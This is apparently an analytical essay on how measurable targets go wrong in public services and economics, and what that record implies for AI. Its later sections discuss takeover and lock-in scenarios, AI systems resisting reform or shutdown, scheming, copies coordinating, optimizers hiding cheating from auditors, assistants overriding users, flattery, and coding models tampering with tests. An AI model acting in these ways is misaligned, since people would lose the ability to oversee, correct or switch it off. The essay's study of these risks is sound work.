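Pooling studies reduces the influence of memorable cases, although it can't reveal losses that none of the studies measured. The broadest attempt, Gerrish's *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations* (2016), combined 2,188 estimates from 49 studies of public bodies and found a small positive average effect. Measuring performance alone had a negligible effect, according to Business of Government. Systems that followed recommended practices, such as training staff and having leaders' support, had effects two to three times the average. How an organization ran its system seemed to matter more than whether it dealt with crime, health or social services.

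Organizations that train their staff and have committed leaders are probably better run in other ways too, so the recommended practices may not account for all of the larger effects. The average also depends on how each study measured performance. A study that used the same figure officials were rewarded for would count successful gaming as improvement.

*Performance management and Public Service Improvement*, a review by PPIW, a Welsh policy institute, is somewhat more favourable. It concludes that performance management can make services more effective and improve results for the people who use them, but finds less hard evidence that it saves money. Measures that cover a whole service seem to work best, provided there are enough similar organizations to compare.

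The evidence is weaker for paying government employees by results. *Does Performance-Related-Pay work?* (2023) combined 48 estimates from 13 studies and found an average correlation below 0.20 between such pay and outcomes, which means that pay accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation. The effect was weaker on performance than on employees' attitudes. The effect was trivial and statistically insignificant in experiments and in studies that took their data from more than one source. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from surveys that ask the same person about both pay and results.

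*Paying for performance to improve the delivery of health interventions* (Diaconu, Falconer and colleagues, 2021) reviews 59 studies from poorer countries for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The studies examined schemes that paid clinics, health workers or districts for results such as vaccinations and births in a health facility. The schemes differed too much for the reviewers to calculate an average effect, so the review gives ranges.

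| Outcome | Compared with business as usual | Compared with other support, mostly similar funding without the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Child deaths 0.2 to 6.5% lower; newborn deaths up to 22% lower in one study and about 6.5% higher in another | Little or no difference |
| Use of services | Inconsistent | Mixed |
| Quality of care | Probably better for children, with scores 5 to 300% higher | Possibly better, especially in family planning and antenatal care |
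| Distorting side effects | Few or none, but few studies looked | No studies |

Except for the scores for children's care, the reviewers rated the evidence on these outcomes as low certainty, meaning the true effect could easily differ enough from the estimate to change a decision.

Comparing clinics with similar funding is more useful for judging targets, because a clinic with more money can buy medicines whether or not it has a target to meet. J-PAL's *Improving health worker performance through pay-for-performance programs* reports that adding performance pay to base pay can improve well-chosen indicators. But a worker who gets both may also have more money than one who gets only base pay.

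*Reviewing the evidence on health financing for effective coverage* (De Walque and Kandpal, 2022) directly compared performance pay with unconditional funding, using pooled data from Cameroon, Nigeria, Rwanda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Clinics with performance pay did little better than clinics given unconditional money and the freedom to spend it, except that more women gave birth in health facilities. De Walque and Kandpal work at the World Bank, which had put more than $2.5 billion into performance-pay schemes, so they had no obvious reason to play down the benefits.

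The bonuses achieved so little partly because they couldn't make up for missing equipment or training. In five African countries, less than a third of the shortfall in antenatal care arose because health workers had the necessary equipment and knowledge but didn't use them. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, about 90 percent of pregnant women received antenatal care, but only about 20 percent received care that met a basic standard. So poor initial performance makes a target more likely to help only if the people under pressure can fix what is wrong, as English hospitals could once they had more money.

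*Financial Incentives to Increase Utilization of Reproductive, Maternal, and Child Health Services* (Neelsen, de Walque and colleagues, 2021) avoided gamed records by accepting only data from household surveys. It combined results for bonuses to clinics, vouchers for patients and cash payments to families who used health services. These incentives modestly increased the use of all six services studied, including vaccination and contraception. The review found weak evidence that the extra income mattered more than the incentive. It excluded effects on services that the schemes did not reward, so it can't show whether clinics neglected them.

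Together, the reviews suggest that the typical target does a little good, which is a better record than the scandals imply. But an average can hide a few disasters, and no review of clinics or city departments would include anything like the Chinese famine.

### GDP and the welfare of whole countries

The most influential proxy is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Governments rarely face a formal penalty for missing a growth target, but voters, investors and rivals judge them by growth.

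Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, tested how closely GDP per person follows a broader measure of welfare. They revised the paper in 2015 and published it in 2016. They imagine someone who will live as a random resident of some country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, or how long they will live. They then ask what fraction of American consumption, λ, would make a life in the United States equally attractive. In a simple version of the calculation,

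log λ = (difference in life expectancy ÷ American life expectancy) × value of a year of life + log (consumption ÷ American consumption) + difference in the value of leisure − ½ × difference in inequality

Each difference is the other country's figure minus the American one, and inequality is the variance of the logarithm of consumption. Suppose people in a country consume 80 percent as much as Americans but live 5 percent longer, with the same leisure and inequality. If a year of life is worth 5 on this scale, log λ is 0.05 × 5 − 0.22, or about 0.03, and λ is about 1.03, so the longer lives slightly more than make up for the lower consumption.

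In 2005 France's GDP per person was 67 percent of the American figure and its consumption per person was 60 percent. But the French lived about three years longer than Americans, worked 535 hours a year per person compared with 877 in the United States, and shared consumption more equally. Each of these advantages added roughly ten percentage points, which brought French welfare to 92 percent of the American level. Most developing countries were further behind the United States in welfare than in income, because their people died younger and inequality was high.

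Across countries, GDP per person and the welfare measure had a correlation of 0.98, yet in the 13 countries with detailed data the two typically differed by about 35 percent. Incomes vary so much between rich and poor countries that a 35 percent difference hardly changes the overall pattern. GDP is therefore good for telling a rich country from a poor one, but much worse for comparing France with the United States.

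The correlation also doesn't show what happens when a government tries to raise GDP. It could, for example, get people to work longer hours, which would reduce their leisure time. This is the causal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, and it can occur however well the two measures correlate across countries.

In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to examine the limits of GDP. In its 2009 report, the commission argued that people often treat GDP as a measure of well-being, although it measures production. Traffic jams, for example, can raise GDP by making drivers buy more petrol. The commission wanted more attention given to household income and its distribution, health, political voice, and whether current living standards can last. It thought no single number could summarize all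 this. Jones and Klenow's measure illustrates the difficulty, because it leaves out the natural environment, public safety, political freedom and most of the effects of illness, and it assumes that everyone has the same preferences.

The United Nations took up the idea again in 2025, when its secretary-general appointed independent experts to recommend a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. *Counting What Counts* (High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 2026) appeared in May. It proposes 31 indicators, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN expert group calls for global shift beyond GDP as progress measure*. In June, member states were still discussing what their negotiations should cover (United Nations, 2026).

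A larger set of numbers makes it harder to ignore health or pollution completely. But a government can publicize whichever of the 31 numbers have improved, and any of them can become a target once money or prestige depends on it. Governments produce many of these statistics themselves, and Martinez's work with satellite images suggests that autocracies already exaggerate growth.

Jones and Klenow also found that welfare grew by an average of 3.1 percent a year between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, compared with 2.1 percent for income. At about 3 percent, living standards double in 24 years instead of 36. Longer lives explain the difference, and life expectancy rose almost everywhere except in sub-Saharan Africa. Many governments adopted performance targets in the same decades, but the timing alone doesn't show that the targets contributed to these gains.

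Timing alone can't justify crediting targets with the gains in welfare. The same years also brought new medicines, wider vaccination, more schooling and more trade, and in rich countries life expectancy had been rising for about a century before modern performance management. Causation may also run the other way, because richer and better-run states can collect more statistics. To credit a particular target, researchers need to compare similar places with and without it, as Chay and Greenstone did for counties just above and below the pollution limit. Critics of targets need the same kind of evidence. The UN group notes that GDP growth has often coexisted with inequality, environmental damage and declining trust, but that doesn't show that pursuing GDP caused them.

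The long-run figures count against the extreme prediction that decades of pursuing GDP growth would drive life expectancy, which GDP leaves out, down to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would predict this only if nobody gave survival any weight, but governments and families valued it directly and spent some of their growing income on it. The welfare figures can't show whether things that people defended less strongly fared as well.

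### Muller, Nguyen and Barber

The best-known general attack on targets is *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018) by the historian Jerry Muller. He criticizes what he calls metric fixation, the belief that standardized numbers can replace judgement based on experience, and that publishing those numbers and tying rewards to them will make institutions perform better. Besides gaming, he stresses harms that occur even when no one cheats. Staff spend time collecting and reporting figures, while managers concentrate on short-term results and avoid experiments whose benefits they can't promise in advance.

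Muller supports some uses of measurement. He praises a project in which Michigan intensive-care units tracked catheter infections and adopted a checklist to prevent them, which reduced the infections by as much as two-thirds. Doctors used the figures to improve their own work, much as the Indian mills used their defect logs. His warnings fit Wells Fargo well, but English waiting times are harder for him to explain, because threats shortened them after voluntary effort had failed to. The pooled reviews also found small average gains where a reader of his book might expect losses, although they measured few of the harms he emphasizes.

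In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes people with rich and subtle values who enter an institution that offers a simple, usually numerical version of those values, and who come to think mainly in terms of that version. For example, someone starts counting steps to be healthy and ends up caring about the count. Law school applicants who might have asked which school suited their aims now often just try to get into the highest-ranked one. Nguyen objects that people should fit their values to their own lives and revise them through experience, whereas institutions design metrics to work the same way for everyone.

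If Nguyen is right, value capture threatens the main way people correct bad targets. The critic of Christiano's argument expected people to notice when a method gives answers they don't want. But someone who has come to want a high score will not notice a problem when the score rises while the original goal suffers.

Many people in the historical cases clearly had not adopted the number as their own goal. Workers at the Chelyabinsk tank factory grumbled about false reports, and Helene Donnelly testified about false waiting times at Stafford. But people who had adopted it would have had no reason to complain, so the surviving testimony may underrepresent them. In De Walque and Kandpal's pooled data from six countries, performance pay had no significant effect on health workers' motivation, satisfaction or well-being. This is only weak evidence against Nguyen, because a worker could be just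 as motivated as before and yet care about different things.

Neth agrees with Nguyen that proxies distort values, but doubts that this alone makes proxies bad, since people may be unable to act on their full values when these are too complicated to measure. For example, someone who walks for exercise and cares too much about their step count may still be healthier than someone who never found a usable goal.

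Michael Barber, who ran Tony Blair's Delivery Unit from 2001 to 2005, defends targets from experience. His unit tracked hospital waits, school results, street crime and late trains. In *Instruction to Deliver* (2007) and other writing, he argues that the alternative to targets was often uninformed professional judgement. In English schools in the 1970s, he says, teachers had wide freedom but little data on which schools or methods were failing children. When people predict that targets will have harmful side effects, he proposes measuring those too, to find out whether they occur. This works only for side effects that somebody has thought of and can measure, so it misses many hidden losses.

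Children's heart surgery in Bristol is a strong example of his point, though not one he used himself. A public inquiry led by Ian Kennedy concluded in 2001 that 30 to 35 more babies had died there between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. The surgeons trusted their own judgement and expected their results to improve. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, collected figures that gave reason to doubt this, but his superiors did not act on them for years.

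Muller could accept the need for Bolsin's figures without wanting to reward or punish surgeons for their results. Barber could reply that the hospital ignored the figures because they carried no consequences. The evidence from New York supports Muller, since the sickest patients appear to have fared worse after death rates were published. Later evidence from England is more favourable to Barber. Bridgewater and colleagues (2007) followed 25,730 bypass patients in the north-west, where hospitals began publishing surgeons' results after the Bristol scandal. Between 1997 and 2005 the death rate fell from 2.4 to 1.8 percent, even though the patients' recorded risk rose, so surgeons did not seem to be turning difficult cases away. But hospitals recorded those risks themselves, and the study included only patients who had surgery. Settling whether surgeons avoided difficult cases would require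 following everyone who needed an operation, as Dranove and colleagues tried to do in New York and Pennsylvania.

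## What the record implies for AI systems given measurable goals

Muller and Barber disagree about how to use metrics, but both assume that people can abandon a bad one. Christiano fears that people will lose this ability because AI systems will run most things and pursue goals that nobody can correct. The record of earlier targets is reassuring only to the extent that AI resembles the tools and institutions that people have corrected before.

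### Dantzig's diet

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a 2019 reply to Christiano on the forum LessWrong, predicts that people will rein in AI as they reined in earlier methods. Its main example is the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a fast way to find the best mix of ingredients, routes or products within fixed limits. He later used it to plan his own diet and promised his wife that he would eat whatever the computer prescribed.

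Dantzig used a computer to find the most filling diet, measuring fullness by the weight of the food minus its water. The resulting diet included 500 gallons of vinegar because his data wrongly listed vinegar as containing no water. He removed vinegar from the list, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He gave up after several more attempts and ate a sensible diet instead.

Dantzig's bad proxy did no harm because the answer was absurd, he would have had to drink the vinegar himself, and nothing would happen unless he acted on the advice. Few historical targets had all these safeguards. Wells Fargo's managers, for example, did not pay the fees on the fake accounts. The critic is right that somebody usually notices a bad proxy, but there is much less evidence in the record that those in charge then stop using it.

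One reply to the critic was that Christiano's worry applies only once AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90 percent, a situation with no precedent. That weakens the critic's appeal to history, but it also means history can't confirm the worry.

Another reply was that early algorithms only gave advice, which people could ignore, while later systems act. Social media feeds already rank billions of posts without a person approving each ranking, and AI agents now write and run software by themselves. A mistake can therefore do harm before anyone has looked at it.

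The critic also asked why measurable goals should be singled out when machine learning has other weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data. The reply on the forum was that progress would probably remove most of those weaknesses, and that the difficulty of getting a system to do what people mean, instead of what they measure, was the most likely to remain. The critic's last objection was that AI had caused little visible harm of this kind by the end of the 2010s. That objection is weaker now that chat assistants have flattered users for approval and coding models have tampered with their own tests. But developers caught those failures, as the critic predicted.

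### Five routes to lock-in

Christiano's essay does not explain in much detail why people could not reverse the process later. Clarke proposes five reasons.

Competition can keep a harmful system in use. A police chief who stops using a biased crime-prediction program, for example, may see recorded crime rise and lose the job. People who profit from a system can also capture its regulators. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the American government in 2019 while legislators were considering new rules.

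The third is that it is unclear whether anything is wrong. Defenders of the system will have excellent figures, because the machines are improving them, while its critics may have only a vague sense that life is worse than it could be.

The fourth is dependence. Clarke asks what would happen if researchers found that electricity would eventually harm humanity. People would look for modifications and try to refute the study, but they would be very unlikely to switch off the grid. Dependence on AI could go deeper, because a society whose doctors and lawyers were mostly machines would close many of the schools that train human ones.

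The last is opposition from the systems themselves. A system that keeps complaints low has a reason to resist a reform that would let complaints rise. How it resists depends on how far ahead it plans. Clarke imagines an automated police service that must minimize complaints by the end of each day. It would not run a long propaganda campaign, but it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that companies and armies gain so much from long-term planning that they will build systems capable of it.

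Competition, capture and ambiguity all occurred in the historical cases and can delay a repair for decades, but permanent lock-in needs a stronger cause. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, thought the main reasons to expect it were people's dependence on an AI system and the system's opposition to being changed. The historical record contains much less of either. Wells Fargo could operate without its quotas, and a quota can't act to prevent its own removal.

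Shah also questioned the police example, arguing that people might, on reflection, prefer less crime with a biased program to more crime with biased officers. Clarke accepted this but added that choosing the program could entrench it and make worse systems harder to refuse later.

### Climate change, farming and New Zealand

Climate change is one of Clarke's three precedents for lock-in. Power companies that burned coal and gas outcompeted those that did not. Five oil companies spent €251 million on lobbying the European Union from 2010, and scientists did not reach a consensus until the 1990s. But the damage lasts because of atmospheric physics, as Clarke points out, not because anyone lost the ability to change policy.

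Farming, the second precedent, may have made the average life worse for thousands of years through epidemics, harder labour and a poorer diet, although researchers dispute the evidence on diet. Farmers could feed more people, so they outnumbered and displaced the hunter-gatherers around them. The farmers' descendants could not go back to hunting and gathering because they were too numerous to live that way and had lost the skills.

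The third is the colonization of New Zealand, where Māori were the only inhabitants in 1769. Each tribe had good reason to sell land for guns and tools, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 percent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once settlers were numerous, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars. By 1872 the settlers had a large say in the country's future, and Māori have never recovered the control they once had.

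None of the three is a clear case of people steering by a proxy. Climate change comes closest, because a company's profits leave out the harm its emissions do. But no authority chose profit as a measure of the climate and then lost control of it. Early farmers were not aiming at a number. Māori lost land to other people with aims of their own, which makes New Zealand a better precedent for AI systems that seek power than for systems that pursue a badly chosen measure. The three cases show that a series of choices, each sensible for the person making it, can lead to a situation nobody can escape, but they don't show that measurable targets tend to cause this.

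Clarke also found cases of lock-in by looking for them, and suggests searching for cases where the same forces failed to produce it. The ozone layer is one such case. Makers of the chemicals that damaged it competed with one another and at first disputed the science, yet governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out, and the layer is recovering. Cheap substitutes made that agreement easier to reach than one on fossil fuels.

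It is also unclear how bad a locked-in world would be. Clarke describes possibilities ranging from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's, in which people corrected the proxies well enough but still missed part of the future's potential.

### Would halfway outcomes last?

Christiano's scenario requires AI that is good enough for people to trust with the economy but still pursues the wrong things. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of AI, doubted in a comment on Christiano's essay that this condition could last. He argued that if AI systems are fairly well aligned with what people want, people will immediately use them to build better-aligned ones and to undo harms such as feeds that maximize clicks. If people have already lost the power to do that, he thought, they will lose nearly all control. He therefore expected one of these two outcomes, though he could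 imagine a patchwork in which AI takes over some countries while people keep control of others.

The argument depends on whether fairly aligned AI can do the repair. Another commenter pointed out that such systems may also aim at the wrong thing when they work on alignment. People could use their proposals safely if they could check them, but supervising AI would not be hard if checking were easy. This objection is a little too strong, since people can often recognize a good solution they could not have found. But the argument is still weak because someone must judge the repair, and the judge's approval is a proxy for its quality.

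Christiano largely agreed that a period of partial control might be short. He thought a robot takeover could follow within about a year of things going badly wrong. He described the slower stage because that is when people could still act. He also thought that, even where people fail, they would probably avoid the crudest failures for a good while, because a plan to tamper with cameras or sensors usually leaves early signs that a weaker AI could spot.

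### Hiring someone cleverer than yourself

The economist Robin Hanson drew on research into *principal-agent problems* to reply to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. These problems arise when one person, the principal, pays another, the agent, to do something the principal can't fully observe. Agents can use what the principal doesn't see to gain extra benefits, called *agency rents*, and principals get less of what they wanted.

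Hanson thinks such losses probably grow in proportion to the value of the work. If an activity doubles in value, the agents' extra earnings and the principal's losses roughly double too, so the principal still gains. Christiano's scenario seems to require losses to grow so much faster than gains that people end up far worse off. Hanson knows of no support for this in the research on agency, where losses are modest even though the models usually assume perfectly rational agents. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old who must hire people to manage a fortune, and argues that it is far from obvious the child would do worse with cleverer advisers.

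The example is a good one, but the young monarch has protections that might not carry over to AI. Courts can punish an adviser who steals, and other adults as clever as the adviser can notice the theft. The models rely on similar protections. Most assume that somebody enforces contracts and that the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if not which one it took. Few include an agent much more capable than the principal.

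Hanson lists factors that make agency problems worse, including hidden information, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can coordinate. AI systems should be easy to replace, since anyone with the software can run another copy. But copies of one model may coordinate unusually well, because each can predict what the others will do.

Christiano has said that his scenario does not need unusually large rents. Ordinary ones would be enough if they accumulate. Suppose that people own everything, that their wealth grows by 10 percent a year, and that AI systems divert 2 percent of it each year to purposes nobody chose and reinvest that at the same rate. If people spend nothing, then after 34 years they are about 13 times richer but control only half of all wealth. Hanson's claim that people gain from their agents and Christiano's claim that they lose control of the future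 would both be right. The numbers are invented, and the result requires AI systems that can keep what they divert, which a program that someone switches off after each task can't do.

More recent work applies the same economics to AI without sharing Hanson's optimism. A comment on Hanson's essay describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which assistants based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's wishes in a simple shopping task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that hidden information and conflicting goals arise both when people delegate to AI and when one AI delegates to another. It treats *scheming*, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals, as a kind of agency problem, and says economists already have terms for some of the behaviour that AI researchers have recently named. If so, Hanson was right to turn to economics,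 but this doesn't establish how large the losses will be.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI system schemes or seeks power. They say economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, who can strike, emigrate or refuse an order. If AI does this work more cheaply, the institutions will have less reason to serve people. Voting and ownership would remain, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these formal controls to weaken too, because a loss of human influence over one institution spreads to the others. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on changing the laws that protect them.

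A similar idea appeared earlier in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction, though no single person or machine causes it.

Many states that live on oil revenue don't need their citizens' taxes and are not very accountable to them, which is some evidence that being needed protects people. But Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, so good institutions that already exist can survive the loss of that dependence. Being needed also doesn't always protect people. Mao's government depended entirely on the villages for grain and still took so much that millions starved. Being needed seems to help people mainly when they can withhold something, and Chinese farmers could neither leave nor refuse.

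Commenting on the paper when it appeared, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. People could then ask their own systems whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. He was more worried that a small group would use AI to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that a loyal assistant helps its owner compete, and that an owner who gives up an advantage to preserve human influence may lose to someone who doesn't. The disagreement is therefore about whether well-informed people can coordinate, and the record is mixed. States agreed to protect the ozone layer, but Meta's settlement makes its strictest limits on teenagers depend on what rival platforms do.

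### What made correction possible before

People were better able to correct bad targets because they had outside data, witnesses and time, because clumsy cheating was easier to detect, and because they could stop pursuing the target. AI changes each of these conditions, though not always for the worse.

Outside data should become far more plentiful. English inspectors read about 10,000 reports to learn how many crimes the police had left out of the records, and a language model could read every report in the country. Software could compare emergency calls with crime reports every night at little cost, a comparison that Washington's police refused to make. AI could also measure things that once seemed impossible to measure, by interviewing every pupil about what makes them curious or every patient about whether the nurses were kind. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, measuring a neglected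 task removes much of the danger in rewarding the others.

The danger returns if the authority attaches rewards to the new measure as well. A model's estimate of kindness is still a proxy, and a hospital could learn which phrases the model scores highly. Google's mistaken penalty on Gemini's written reasoning spoiled that reasoning as a check in the same way. AI makes outside data cheaper to collect, but someone has to resist using the data as a target.

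If AI runs hospitals and police forces, fewer people will likely be there to witness wrongdoing. Helene Donnelly could testify about false waiting times because she was a nurse on the ward, and Adrian Schoolcraft could record his supervisors because he was in the room. AI systems might fill the gap if developers trained them to report wrongdoing, and nobody can intimidate them by threatening their jobs. But if one copy of a model stays silent in a given situation, the other copies probably will too, whereas nurses each decide for themselves whether to speak up.

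Investigators can examine a machine in ways they can't examine a person, for example by running it again from the same starting point. In the discussion below Clarke's essay, Shah argued that machine learning systems are already easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing people one at a time need not make an organization harder to understand. A commenter called Ofer replied that it is easier to learn why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because you can ask the editor. Chat models can now answer such questions, but their answers may not describe what happened inside them. Clarke added that organizations made of AI may not copy the human division of labour. Human firms have junior staff partly because people need to learn, and a firm of machines does not need that layer or the paper trail it leaves.

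Investigators could detect past cheating more easily because it was clumsy. Chicago teachers left identical strings of answers on students' tests, and ambulance services recorded a suspicious spike in response times at eight minutes. A capable optimizer could spread its false answers or times evenly and leave no such trace, so AI weakens correction most by making cheating harder to detect. Auditors will have AI too, and they start with an advantage if they hold data that the optimizer has never seen. They lose that advantage if the optimizer can learn from each audit it fails.

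AI could leave less time to correct a bad target, or it could make correction faster. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it could replace every copy at once. But the same central control means that a fault reaches every user at once, whereas the Bristol eye hospital harmed only its own patients. Neth cites deployment on this scale as one reason proxy failure matters more for AI. Clarke notes that faster change may also alarm people into acting, whereas climate change has been slow enough to ignore. Some evidence, however, takes decades to gather. Economists could not show that cleaner air had raised earnings until people born in the early 1970s reached about 30.

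For now, software is probably easier to stop than an institution. When a developer restored an old version of a chatbot, it didn't have to retrain a workforce or overcome a ministry's resistance. Stopping will become harder as people come to depend on the software, and the protests over the loss of GPT-4o suggest that this dependence has already begun on a small scale.

### METR's review of Anthropic

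AI developers now publish assessments of how dangerous their models are, and outsiders have begun to check those assessments. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR examined the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

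The review is a better outside check than most in the historical record. METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR also published an unwelcome conclusion promptly, while Stafford's managers had spent months explaining away their hospital's death rate.

But METR was mostly judging evidence that Anthropic had produced. New York's auditors had the same difficulty with crimes officers never wrote down. The reason for METR's reassurance is also temporary. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would show when the risk had risen.

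### Changing the proxy or stopping

Neth considers how someone who has to use a proxy can avoid the harm. One remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out how to do this in their model by comparing how much value each feature adds for the resources it uses. In the example of happiness and beauty, suppose the planner has reached (4, 2), with happiness at 4 and beauty at 2. Each further unit of a good doubles the resources it uses, so a small increase in happiness there takes four times the resources of an equal increase in beauty but adds the same value. The planner should therefore shift resources to beauty until equal increases in either take the same resources. This happens at (3.32, 3.32), the best attainable state.

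With many features, the new proxy at each step includes the feature that adds most for the resources it uses and the one that adds least, while all the others stay fixed. Repeating this leads to the best state. But the planner must be able to measure every feature, know how much each one matters, and hold the others fixed. Neth objects that someone who could do all this would not need a proxy. The proof also assumes that things can get worse without limit. Using several proxies at once requires less of the planner, and machine learning researchers do train groups of reward models for this purpose, but a group can still leave out something important if none of its models measures it.

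Neth's other remedy is to pursue the best available proxy until things get worse, then stop and look for a better one. The planner only needs to know whether total value is rising or falling. This does not guarantee the best outcome, and the result depends on how soon the planner notices a decline. Suppose again that the planner starts at (2, 2), leaves beauty alone until resources run out, and then trades it for more happiness.

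| When the planner stops | Happiness | Beauty | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as value begins to fall | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Slightly late | 4.2 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Never | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises by only 5 percent between the first row and the second, but by the second row more than 60 percent of the eventual loss has happened. A delay that would have done no harm early in the programme does a lot of harm near the end. A stronger optimizer reaches that stage sooner, which leaves less time to notice the problem.

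A planner who sees value falling has to know why before dropping the proxy. If a natural disaster or a hostile rival is responsible, dropping it might make matters worse. The planner must also be able to drop it. Neth notes that laws and institutions can keep a failing policy in place, and that an AI system may prevent people from switching it off. Some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, though researchers disagree about how much of this was role-play. Neth still thinks it is probably easier to build systems that allow shutdown than to find the right proxy for every situation.
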